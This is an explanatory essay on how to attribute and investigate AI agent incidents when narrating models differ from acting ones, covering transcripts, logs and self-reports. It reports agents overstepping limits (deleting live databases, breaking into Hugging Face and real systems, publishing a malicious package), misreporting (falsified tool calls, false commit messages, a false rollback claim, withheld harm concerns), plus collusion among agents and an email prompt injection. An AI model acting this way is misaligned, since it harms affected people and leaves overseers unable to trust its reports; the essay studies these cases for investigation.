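# Responsibility for an AI agent's actions when another model writes the account

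## Who acted, who tells the story and who is in charge

An AI agent is a language model that a program connects to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database, so that the model's text can change things outside the conversation. People use agents to write software, manage files and do office work. Sometimes an agent deletes, sends or publishes something when nobody wanted it to. The person in charge then asks what happened, and a model often writes the answer.

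The answers can sound like confessions. In *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, mistook a live system for a test system. Backups saved only part of the data, and the programmer had given the agent unrestricted permissions. In November 2026, an agent assigned to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent then wrote: "I deleted your files through my own carelessness."

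When a person writes "I did this," they are testifying to something they did and remember doing. The same sentence from a model doesn't guarantee either, because the writer may be a different model than the one that acted, or a copy that has seen only a summary of the work. The sentence also leaves out the human who chose the task and gave the agent access.

### An agent run, step by step

An agent run is one continuous piece of work, from its instructions to its end, in which a model takes actions through tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model only generates text, and a surrounding program, the harness, executes the commands. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the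 current working folder and, last, the user's request. The model responds to the prompt, usually with some reasoning followed by either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in that folder". If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which reasons again and issues the next call. One user request can set off hundreds of calls.

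The cycle stops, and the harness treats the work as finished, when the model writes a message with no tool call. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". This message is the final report of the run, and the model generates it from the prompt so far, just as it generated everything before it. The loop Bolin describes has no step that compares the message with the files on the disk.

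The transcript of a run is the stored sequence of instructions, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Some systems keep more complete transcripts than others. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, expresses the same loop mathematically. At step t the agent receives an observation xₜ and holds a memory mₜ. From these it draws the relevant context, produces reasoning rₜ, forms a plan and picks an action uₜ, and the tool returns a result oₜ. The memory then updates as mₜ₊₁ = ψ(mₜ, hₜ), where hₜ = (xₜ, uₜ, oₜ) and ψ is the system's rule for storing experience. The reasoning rₜ shapes the action but does not appear in hₜ, so an agent built strictly to this formula would carry forward what it saw, what it did and what the tool returned, but not its reasoning.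 Products differ in whether they keep the reasoning. Codex sends it back to the model in encrypted form with the rest of the history.

### Weights, instances and "the same model"

Training a language model sets its weights, a very large set of numbers stored in a file. A company can load the same file onto thousands of machines at once. An instance is one running copy with its own context, which is the text the model uses to generate its output, such as the instructions, the conversation and the tool results. The weights do not change during a run, so anything specific to that run is in the context. In Codex, the harness resends the history with every request because the server does not rely on a stored copy.

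A model can take in only so much text at once, a limit called the context window. When a long run approaches this limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction, and the agent continues from there. By the end of the run, even the instance that did the work may have only a condensed version of its early steps.

"The same model did it" can mean the same weights, the same instance or the same family. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) gives a test for each. If "model" means the weights, anything with exactly those weights counts as the same model, wherever it runs. If it means the instance, which is one process with one context, a second process running an identical context does not count. If it means the family, as when people use "Claude" for a whole line of models from one maker, every version and successor counts. The paper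 adds a model's goal and its preferences as other candidates.

Hao and Ho also showed how easily training can change what a model means by "I". They trained five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues for each definition, with every preference and value judgment filtered out. They told each model that an identical deployment existed elsewhere and asked whether that deployment was the model itself. Before training, fewer than 1% of responses were yes. After training, 70% were yes with the weights definition, 39% with the family definition and none with the instance definition. The question was staged, and a model explaining a real accident might use "I" differently. Still, if 1,200 short dialogues about definitions can change what "I" covers, a reader cannot tell from the pronoun alone which piece of software acted.

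Philosophers have not settled the matter either. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses a stricter view, on which a change of model ends the virtual instance even if the conversation continues on the user's screen, so one chat window can hold two speakers in succession.

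### Four roles

Four parties matter after an incident. The acting model is the one whose outputs caused the actions in the run. The narrating model is the one that describes or explains the run afterwards, and it may also be the acting model. The operator is the person or organisation that set the agent to work and gave it its tools and permissions. The developer is the company that trained the model. One company can be both operator and developer, for instance when it tests its own agents.

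No single party is likely to know everything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what information each party may have. Developers and the businesses that deploy agents may have the reasoning text, the system documentation and the log of recent changes to the model, while outsiders usually have none of these. The user may know things the developer does not, such as which accounts the agent could open and what software was on the machine.

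Ezell and colleagues list excessive access, meaning more tools or wider privileges than the task needs, among the causes of incidents. In one case they cite, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. The operator's choices matter more here than they may seem to, because an agent's built-in restrictions may not cover every tool. In Codex, as Bolin notes, they cover only the built-in command line, and any other tool has to enforce its own limits. An operator who connects a database tool using a key with broad privileges is deciding how much damage a wrong command can do.

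### How actor and narrator come apart

The narrator can stand at very different distances from the action.

| Who writes the account | Same weights as the actor? | What the narrator works from |
|---|---|---|
| The same instance, asked later | Yes | Its own context, perhaps after compaction |
| A fresh instance of the same model | Yes | Only what someone hands to it |
| A different model, switched in during the session | No | The conversation, often without the earlier reasoning |
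| A lead agent reporting on its subagents | Sometimes | The subagents' final messages |
| A model summarising another model's reasoning | No | The full reasoning text |
| Analysis agents reading stored transcripts | Sometimes | Whatever the transcript holds |

Switching models mid-session is ordinary. Anthropic lets users of its apps pick another model at any point in a conversation, and the app sometimes switches models without the user asking. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, automated safety checks review each request to the company's Fable models. If a check flags a request in certain fields, the app re-runs it by default on an Opus model. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation then stays on Opus.

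Programmers who use the models directly get similar traces. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, one field in each reply names the model that produced it, and a marker shows where one model handed over to another. But the marker appears only on the turn in which a model declined. For about an hour afterwards, the service can send turns straight to the second model without a marker, so an investigator has to work out the switch from other fields.

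When a conversation switches models, the new model cannot always see the earlier model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Release notes* state that a conversation that moves onto Claude Fable 5.2 keeps the reasoning of other models, while one that moves from Fable 5.2 to any other model loses Fable 5.2's reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* adds that after a refusal, the model that takes over cannot read the thinking of the model that declined. A successor without that reasoning can still see its predecessor's words, earlier tool calls and their results, but it would have to reconstruct the reasons behind them.

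Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a case from August 2026 in which the programmer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up temporary files. Fable wrote it and started a new copy of itself to look for flaws. Anthropic's harness flagged the script as risky and moved the session down to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, which ran the safety test. Guillemot lost 700 GB as a result, including a week's work. The outlet says only that the downgrade may have contributed, and that caution seems right, since nobody can rerun the session with Fable left in place. But any model in that session that wrote "I deleted your files" would have been simplifying, because one model had written the script and another was running the test when the files were deleted.

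A different kind of gap between action and account arises when a lead agent hands parts of a job to subagents and then tells the user what the team did. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes each subagent as "an isolated Claude instance with its own context window". Commands and results stay inside the subagent, and Anthropic's developer documentation states that only its final message goes back to the lead. The lead is therefore passing on the subagents' reports. If a subagent's final message is wrong, the lead has nothing else in its context to check it against unless it inspects the work itself.

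According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the text in a Claude model's "thinking" panel is a summary written by a different model, and the acting model never receives it. A user might mistake this summary for the acting model's own reasoning. Even an operator who distrusts the final report and turns to the reasoning is therefore reading a second model's account. On many models, the default setting returns no reasoning text at all.

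Analysis agents are the furthest from the action, and people use them because there is too much material to review by hand. Qi and colleagues describe how one invented fact or wrong tool call can pass from agent to agent until the original error is hard to see. They consider searching long runs by hand for the responsible agent and step inefficient and impossible to scale.

### An invented example

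In this invented case, a company that takes bookings for small hotels keeps a live database of reservations and a test copy. An engineer asks three agents to empty the test copy: a planner, a coder and a checker, all instances of one model, Model A. The engineer gives them a credential that gives access to both databases, because a narrower one would have taken longer to arrange.

The run lasts 20 steps. At step 3 the planner writes "empty the bookings database" and leaves out the word "test". At step 8 the coder opens a settings file and finds the address of the live database. At step 11 the coder writes "this is probably the test copy" in its chain of thought and does not check. At step 14 it issues the delete command, and the harness runs it, deleting the live reservations. At step 17 the checker confirms that the command finished without an error and that the database is empty, and passes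 the work. At step 20 the planner reports that the job is done.

The next morning the engineer goes back to the session and asks where the reservations are. The session now runs on Model B, a different model from the same family. Model B reads the conversation and writes, "I deleted the database by mistake."

Almost every word in that sentence needs checking. "I" is wrong if it means the instance or the weights, since Model B issued no command, and is right only if a whole family loosely counts as one. "Deleted" fits step 14, where the coder gave the command, but the planner's missing word and the checker's approval also contributed. "The database" could mean the live one or the test one, all of it or part, with or without a backup, and the engineer needs to know which before doing anything else. "By mistake" is the hardest to check because it is a claim about what led the coder to act at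 step 14, and the best evidence for it is the line at step 11, which Model B may never have seen. Even if the coder did confuse the two databases, the settings file and the planner's wording contributed to the confusion. The sentence also doesn't mention the credential.

The engineer and the hotels still need to know whether the account is true, whose action it was, and who must answer for it. A better account would record that an instance of Model A, working as the coder, mistook the live reservations for the test copy and deleted them at step 14. That would deal with the first question and most of the second. The third would remain open, because neither model chose the credential or can pay a hotel for a weekend of lost bookings.

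## The record an account is drawn from

The record of an agent run is everything that people or machines stored about it, including the transcript, the logs of other computers the agent reached, and any files and messages the agent left. In the invented hotel case, the database server would have its own log of the deletion. The transcript would contain the delete command from step 14, the coder's remark at step 11 that "this is probably the test copy", and the planner's closing report that the job was done. An investigator should not trust these entries equally, because the server logged the deletion independently of the agents, whereas the planner wrote its misleading report from whatever was in its context.

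How far an entry can be trusted depends on who wrote it and whether the agent could have changed it. The table orders the layers of a record on that basis, starting with those furthest from the agent's control. A commit message, in the fifth row, is the short description a programmer attaches to a code change.

| Layer | Who writes it | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of outside systems, such as a network monitor or another company's server | Machines that take no part in the run | Only by breaking into those machines |
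| Tool calls and their results | The model writes the call; the harness runs it and stores the result | Not normally, though agents have managed it |
| Raw chain of thought | The acting model, as it works | It chooses the words but normally cannot edit them later |
| Summary of the reasoning | A second model that the developer runs | Only indirectly, through the reasoning the second model reads |
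| Working notes, commit messages and compaction summaries | Usually the acting model | Often, and it chose the wording to begin with |
| Final report | The acting model | It can write whatever it likes |

The safest layers of the record, those that don't depend on what the agent writes, tend to explain the least. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned that agents in one of its security tests were acting against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the first sign was an alert from its security monitoring that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The alert did not depend on anything the agent wrote, but it also didn't show what the agent was trying to do, so staff had to go through the agent's activity to find out.

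### The Hugging Face incident

In a much larger case the same month, agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside investigation of the incident. Two of its investigators came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

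OpenAI was running a security test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of secret data, called the flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken in the specified way, which means many agents were unintentionally given an impossible task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but they shared a store of software packages, and some noticed traces of the others in it. On the evening of July 8, one agent turned part of the store into a message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used.

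Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they assumed that a scoring model would read each transcript and reject any flag obtained by a forbidden route. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it, and some looked for clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. The next day agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many runs ended early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13.

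The imagined check gave the agents a reason to falsify their transcripts, which were also the main evidence that investigators would later have.

### What the Hugging Face record left out

The investigators had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. The board copy held more than 70,000 messages and files after they reassembled the longer files, which agents had posted in pieces. Most transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Three people could not read that much in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors of their own.

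To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because the transcripts had gaps, the actions they could see covered a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, either figure could be off by several points.

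The 90% is also a share of activity on one message board, not of everything the agents did. Agents passed messages and files through other channels, including outside services and Hugging Face itself. METR's scans suggested that those channels carried a small minority of the relevant traffic.

Some of the gaps came from resets of an agent's container, the isolated software environment it worked in. A reset wiped recent activity from the transcript and returned the agent's context to an earlier point, but anything the agent had posted stayed on the board. The board could therefore hold a message that its author had no record of writing. If asked about it, the agent could have honestly denied writing the message and been wrong.

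The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only an approximate start and end for each run. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the rest with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact ones. They warn that the times in their charts may contain small errors. The estimates are probably good enough to show the broad course of the attack. They are less reliable for establishing whether one agent acted before or after reading another's instructions, because a few minutes can change the answer.

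The choice of transcripts also affected the story. During their first two visits to OpenAI, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The term "PHASEONE" came up in messages and reasoning, and they took it to be a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, and they learned that PHASEONE was a name, usually for an agent that had handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. An account based on the earlier reading would have mistaken one of the main participants for a stage of the work.

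### False entries

METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. In each falsified call, the transcript shows a different command from the one the agent ran. Every case METR found was a small test and easy to spot, and none falsified the history of a whole run.

The true number is probably higher. The investigators used an AI classifier to search for falsified calls, and they later found cases it had missed, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Well-made falsifications would also be the hardest to find. METR argues, however, that if agents had moved on from crude tests to tampering that left no trace, the search should have found some cases of middling quality, and it found none. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a search known to have missed cases.

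Interest in tampering was much more common than success. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in it, and some earlier, looser counts were around 50%. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer rather than a human reader. This aim matters when judging the agents, but a false entry misleads a human investigator just as well.

The investigators found no case in which an agent had changed its transcript after the fact. Some agents deleted log files inside their own containers even though they had worked out that the real record was probably elsewhere. One of them, which could not reach that record, wrote, "External scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps."

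It is less certain that the message board was unaltered, because agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted it by July 19, and OpenAI copied it on July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the board, since they had little reason to and none of the attempts METR saw had worked, but it does not rule this out. An agent may gain control of a log it could not change at first, which is a reason to copy logs early and store the copies somewhere the agent has never had access to.

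In one respect, the incident reversed the order of the table. Tool calls are normally the firmer evidence, but here the agents' reasoning was often frank about falsifications that the tool calls concealed, so an investigator with only the tool calls would have been worse off. The agents showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR is not sure why, but it raises the possibility that the agents had never learned to worry about a scorer reading their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on it.

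### Accounts inside the record

Every entry below the raw chain of thought in the table is already a narrative, because a person or model chose what to include and put it into words. An investigator who treats such an entry as raw evidence is relying on an earlier narrator.

An agent's commit messages are its own account of its changes, which is easy to forget because they look like bookkeeping. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private codebase and gave the change an inaccurate, harmless-sounding commit message. Anyone skimming the list of changes would have read the agent's cover story where programmers expect a plain description.

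An agent can also revise such a history after writing it. In the AISI incident, a GitHub user publicly identified malware in code that an agent had submitted. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent then rewrote its code history to remove the evidence and claimed that the malicious content was there by accident. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent inserted a new variant of the malicious code while claiming to have fixed a mistake.

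A different weakness of compaction summaries is that the model continues from whatever they contain. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's follow-up study of Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model behind most of the incident. They generated a summary of the original run just before a key event, edited it to include facts the model had never come across, and let the model continue in a simulation. The edits stood in for things the model would have seen earlier in the run.

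The model sometimes reasoned about contradictions between the edits and the rest of the summary, so it does not necessarily accept everything in a summary. But an accidental error that contradicted nothing would enter the run just as the researchers' deliberate changes did. The agent could then repeat the error in its later notes and final report, and an investigator who found it in all three places might mistake the repetition for confirmation.

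### Reasoning that a second model has summarised

Another model writes the summary that users see as a Claude model's "thinking", and the same arrangement complicated AISI's first investigation. Willison (2026) describes a figure from its technical report in which the agent has two fake accounts support each other in public. A line beside their comments, labelled "MODEL REASONING (SUMMARISED)", is about posting the second comment a few minutes later "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

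The line is strong evidence of a plan to deceive. It begins with "I'll", as though Mythos 5 were speaking, but the label means that a second model worded it. That model may have copied the sentence almost exactly or condensed it from several pages, so a reader of the figure cannot tell whether Mythos 5 itself used the word "coordinated".

The Record, drawing on AISI's technical report, describes how the smaller model that Anthropic uses to write summaries apparently stopped partway through one and wrote a refusal. It declined to help with social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), breaking into accounts or dodging security controls, then resumed the summary. AISI took the refusal as support for the view that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive.

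The refusal is some evidence that the hidden reasoning involved social engineering, because a summariser is unlikely to refuse on that ground when the text is about something else. It is much weaker evidence of what Mythos 5 believed was real. The summariser might also have refused if the plan was to trick an imaginary developer in a staged exercise, and AISI said it was unsure whether the agent thought it was in one. The refusal also replaced the part of the summary that an investigator would most want to read.

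For the October study, Järviniemi and colleagues had the full, unsummarised reasoning and unredacted transcripts, so their quotations are the model's own words. Access to the raw text does not show whether a model's own words give the real reasons for its actions.

### Finding the right transcripts

Even a complete and accurate transcript plays no part in the account if nobody has looked at it. AISI was able to review all 122 runs of its test, more than 212,000 messages, by combining automated scanning with manual analysis by experts, but a large developer has far more to search.

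Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. On July 30 it announced three incidents. It had used AI agents for the search to save time, and the search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August while gathering material for an outside investigator. The missed set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026.

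Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first scan checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, about one in fifty, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

Finding the four known cases again is a useful check on the search, but four is a small number, and Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. The first stage would have excluded any incident whose transcript showed no sign of internet access, so Claude would never have read it. The second stage relied on a Claude model's judgement of what other Claude models had done. The wider search makes it much less likely that Anthropic has overlooked another serious break-in, but it does not establish that there were only four.

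### What to keep

Investigators cannot recover records that nobody stored. Ezell and colleagues (2025) give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The public advisories do not establish whether the model failed to tell the hidden instructions from a user's request, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, which the advisories do not include.

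They recommend that developers and the businesses that deploy agents store, by default, the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, such as filters and the code that passes text between the model and its tools. Each entry should have a timestamp and identifiers for the session and for the model or component involved. The Hugging Face investigators had no timestamps for individual actions. In the hotel case, the identifiers would show that Model A issued the delete command and Model B wrote the apology.

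They also want a record of how the agent used each tool, including what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, the tool's state before and after, and how the agent got access, for instance through a user's credentials or an account it created for itself. In the hotel case, an investigator would find the engineer's overly broad credential in this record. Developers should also log changes to each model version so that investigators can check whether a recent update introduced the problem.

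Because complete logs contain a lot of private information, Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted versions, while the full logs remain available to investigators who ask. They would have developers keep logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation requires more time. They would allow longer storage from the start for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases through a user's accounts. They cite Anthropic's practice at the time of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies.

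Incidents can stay hidden for much longer than 30 days. Anthropic's fourth case took place in January and came to light in August. If a 30-day limit had applied to those internal tests, the transcript would have been deleted months before anyone knew to look for it. Some approved customers also have agreements under which the developer stores nothing unless the law requires it. In those cases, according to the paper, a full investigation may be impossible.

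A transcript is also more useful when the model that produced it is still available. Ezell and colleagues recommend giving investigators secure access to the same version of the model to reconstruct what happened. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, restarting the model from chosen points in its transcript and changing the evidence it saw to see whether its actions changed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. METR had the model's transcripts but could not run it.

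## Self-reports: why the acting model says it acted

An investigator with a good transcript can see what an agent did and often what it wrote just beforehand. The easiest way to find out why the agent acted is to ask it. Its answer is a self-report, which means anything the acting model writes about its own actions, beliefs or reasons, including a line in its chain of thought such as "I believe this is a simulation".

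### One sentence, four possible origins

Suppose the engineer in the hotel case reopens the coder's session, still running on Model A, and asks why it deleted the live reservations. It answers, "I mistook the live database for the test copy." The model could have produced that answer in four ways.

When the acting model explains the delete command at step 14, it may be drawing on whatever actually led to the command. When the same weights process the same text again, they recompute essentially the same internal values, so a later answer can use the computation behind an earlier output. This is no longer possible for text that compaction has replaced, and it was never possible for Model B.

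The model may instead be inferring the cause from the transcript. It reads "this is probably the test copy" at step 11 and draws the obvious conclusion, as the engineer could have done. The conclusion may well be right, but it provides no evidence beyond that line.

Confabulation is giving a plausible explanation without access to the real cause and without intent to deceive. If the coder would have emptied any database it was connected to, the "mistake" it reports fits the facts but doesn't explain why it acted. If the coder recognised the live address at step 8 and is now concealing this, its explanation is a lie.

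The wording is identical in all four cases, so an investigator cannot tell them apart by reading the answer more closely. The investigator has to test the answer against other evidence, for instance by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the action changes.

### What people know about their own reasons

Psychologists have found the same problem in people. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none of them mentioned position when explaining why. When the researchers asked directly whether position had affected their choice, almost all of them said no.

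In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Those whose list included "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to say "Tide". When asked why, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it, and they hardly ever mentioned the word pairs.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behavior by applying a general theory of why anyone would do such a thing. As evidence, they gave outsiders only a description of the situation and asked them to guess the causes. The outsiders gave much the same explanations as the participants, and the participants were no more accurate. But Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can report what they were attending to or what they planned, and that their explanations are often right when the real cause is also the obvious one.

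A language model was trained on an enormous number of human explanations, which it can draw on to guess why it acted. Experiments are needed to determine whether it also has a better basis for explaining its actions.

### What a confession would need

Treating a model's confession as an explanation of why it acted assumes that the model has access to its reasons, that it reports them honestly, and that the question does not shape the answer. If any of these assumptions fails, the stated reason may still be correct, but the confession is weak evidence for it.

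In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent made by the company Replit when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The agent told him that it had panicked and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, was impossible. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked, which disproved the agent's second claim but didn't show whether it had panicked.

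The claim about the rollback made the accident look worse than it was, so self-protection is a poor explanation for the error. The agent probably had no good information about the backup system and produced an answer anyway. Lemkin could check the rollback claim by trying it, but he had no comparable way to check whether anything like panic had led to the deletion. A reader impressed by the message's frankness might have believed both statements.

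### The Mythos 5 package incident

The most detailed test of the three assumptions comes from one of the break-ins that Anthropic found in its own transcripts. Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. By about its 30th action, the model had reached the real internet with credentials it found inside the exercise.

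A document in the exercise mentioned that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a certain Python package. Nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Mythos 5 decided to register the name, upload malicious code under it and wait for the user to install the package. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution.

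The model took more than a thousand actions to get an account. It tried one email provider after another and looked for a phone number to register with, and for cryptocurrency to pay for one, before it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It published three versions of the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One scanner leaked its credentials during the installation, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session timed out while the model was preparing another.

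Mythos 5's chain of thought repeatedly called the situation a simulation. When the security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. At action 81 it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82 it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

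When Anthropic announced this incident and two others in July, it called them closer to operational failures and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated this explanation, reporting that Mythos 5 uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation".

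In September Anthropic withdrew the claim. It wrote that it should have avoided such strong statements "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and that its wish to disclose the incidents promptly had limited the first analysis. It now believes that the model's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and that the model pursued its task recklessly. The known facts of the attack had hardly changed since the July version, which made the incident look mainly like a fault in the test set-up, but the September version attributed it to a fault in the model as well.

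### Pausing a run to ask

To get much of the new evidence, the researchers cut the transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a message from a human asking about the situation, and let Mythos 5 answer, as though someone had interrupted the run. They could repeat the same question many times, reword it, or move it to another point.

This has an advantage over asking the next morning, because the model answers from the context it had at that moment, before later events could influence its answers. But the instance that uploaded the package never received any of these questions. The answers come from new instances with the same weights, given the same text, so they show what the model tends to say in that position.

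Anthropic's other method is to rerun the model with altered evidence. This doesn't depend on the model's explanation, so it can help check whether the explanation is right.

### Did the model know its reasons?

Mythos 5 said it went ahead because the internet looked simulated. To see how the evidence looked without the rest of the run, Anthropic showed each tool output on its own to separate instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs pointed to a real system. In its chain of thought during the original run, Mythos 5 clearly reached that judgment in only three cases, about 1% of all actions. It described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not comment either way on the other 27%.

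The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something in the context of the run changed how it interpreted that evidence. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the separate instances were asked directly, while the original instance's reasoning was spontaneous. The original instance also had a reason to expect a simulation, since its prompt said there was no internet. These differences might explain part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain nearly all of it over 1,800 actions.

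Rerunning the model with altered evidence gives a more direct test. If Mythos 5 acted because it thought the target was simulated, it should act less often when it stops thinking so. Anthropic reran the model from action 67, where it was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the target was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%.

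A stronger edit did change the model's behavior. When the tool output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its belief about the target therefore had some influence, but only when it was nearly certain the target was real. The explanation "I thought it was a simulation" leaves out that the model would usually have been no less likely to go ahead if it had thought the target might be real.

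Another influence was the model's own recent activity. Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. When this message came last in the context, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time. When three turns of its own work followed the message, it stopped 40% of the time. Anthropic calls this effect momentum and suspects that it also affected how the model read new evidence. Like the position of the stockings, momentum is a cause that someone explaining a choice would be unlikely to think of.

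Even an accurate reason can explain less than it seems to. In another of the incidents, an internal research model broke into outside systems, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. The name did affect its behaviour, because the model never stopped in reruns that used a fictional name instead. But even with the real name, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. A report that the model stopped because it recognised a real company would therefore be true, but would badly mislead readers about how reliably such recognition made it stop.

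### Did it report them honestly?

Lack of access would explain much of this without any dishonesty. To look for concealment, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm. In versions that told the model its answer was a private note the operators would not read, admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model withholds such concerns when it communicates with people.

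That is a reasonable reading, but the word "private" may suggest that the questioner expects a secret, as well as that no one else is listening. A model that tends to supply what a questioner seems to want would then admit more. Anthropic itself says the effect is not large.

When Mythos 5 had conceded some chance of harm, usually as a hedge such as "10% chance", the company's researchers also asked it why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it retreated and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that the target was real at 5%. When the researchers pressed it, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less, though it had received no new evidence about the target.

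Anthropic argues that, since such answers contradict each other, at least one of them cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. But Mythos 5 may have had no settled estimate and produced a new one each time somebody asked. In that case the answers would not be lies, but they would be of little use as evidence of what the model believed when it acted.

The researchers also used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into a written description. Of 234 actions whose reasoning called the environment simulated, 44 had a description indicating that the environment was real, though the reasoning expressed no doubt that it was simulated. These descriptions can also be confabulated, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading in its reasoning.

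Another limitation of all the percentages is that other language models sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers could not check every one by hand. They trust comparisons more than single rates, so the increase from 13% to 27% is better evidence than either number alone.

### How far the question shaped the answer

The time at which someone asked made a large difference. Anthropic put the question of whether Mythos 5's actions might affect real systems at many points in the transcript, with these approximate results:

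| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after committing to the upload (action 70) | Peak of 88% |
| Until action 170 | Around 60% |
| Action 250 | 15% |
| After the first compaction (action 870), including publication of the package | Near zero |
| After the second compaction (action 1,690) | 40%, settling around 30% |

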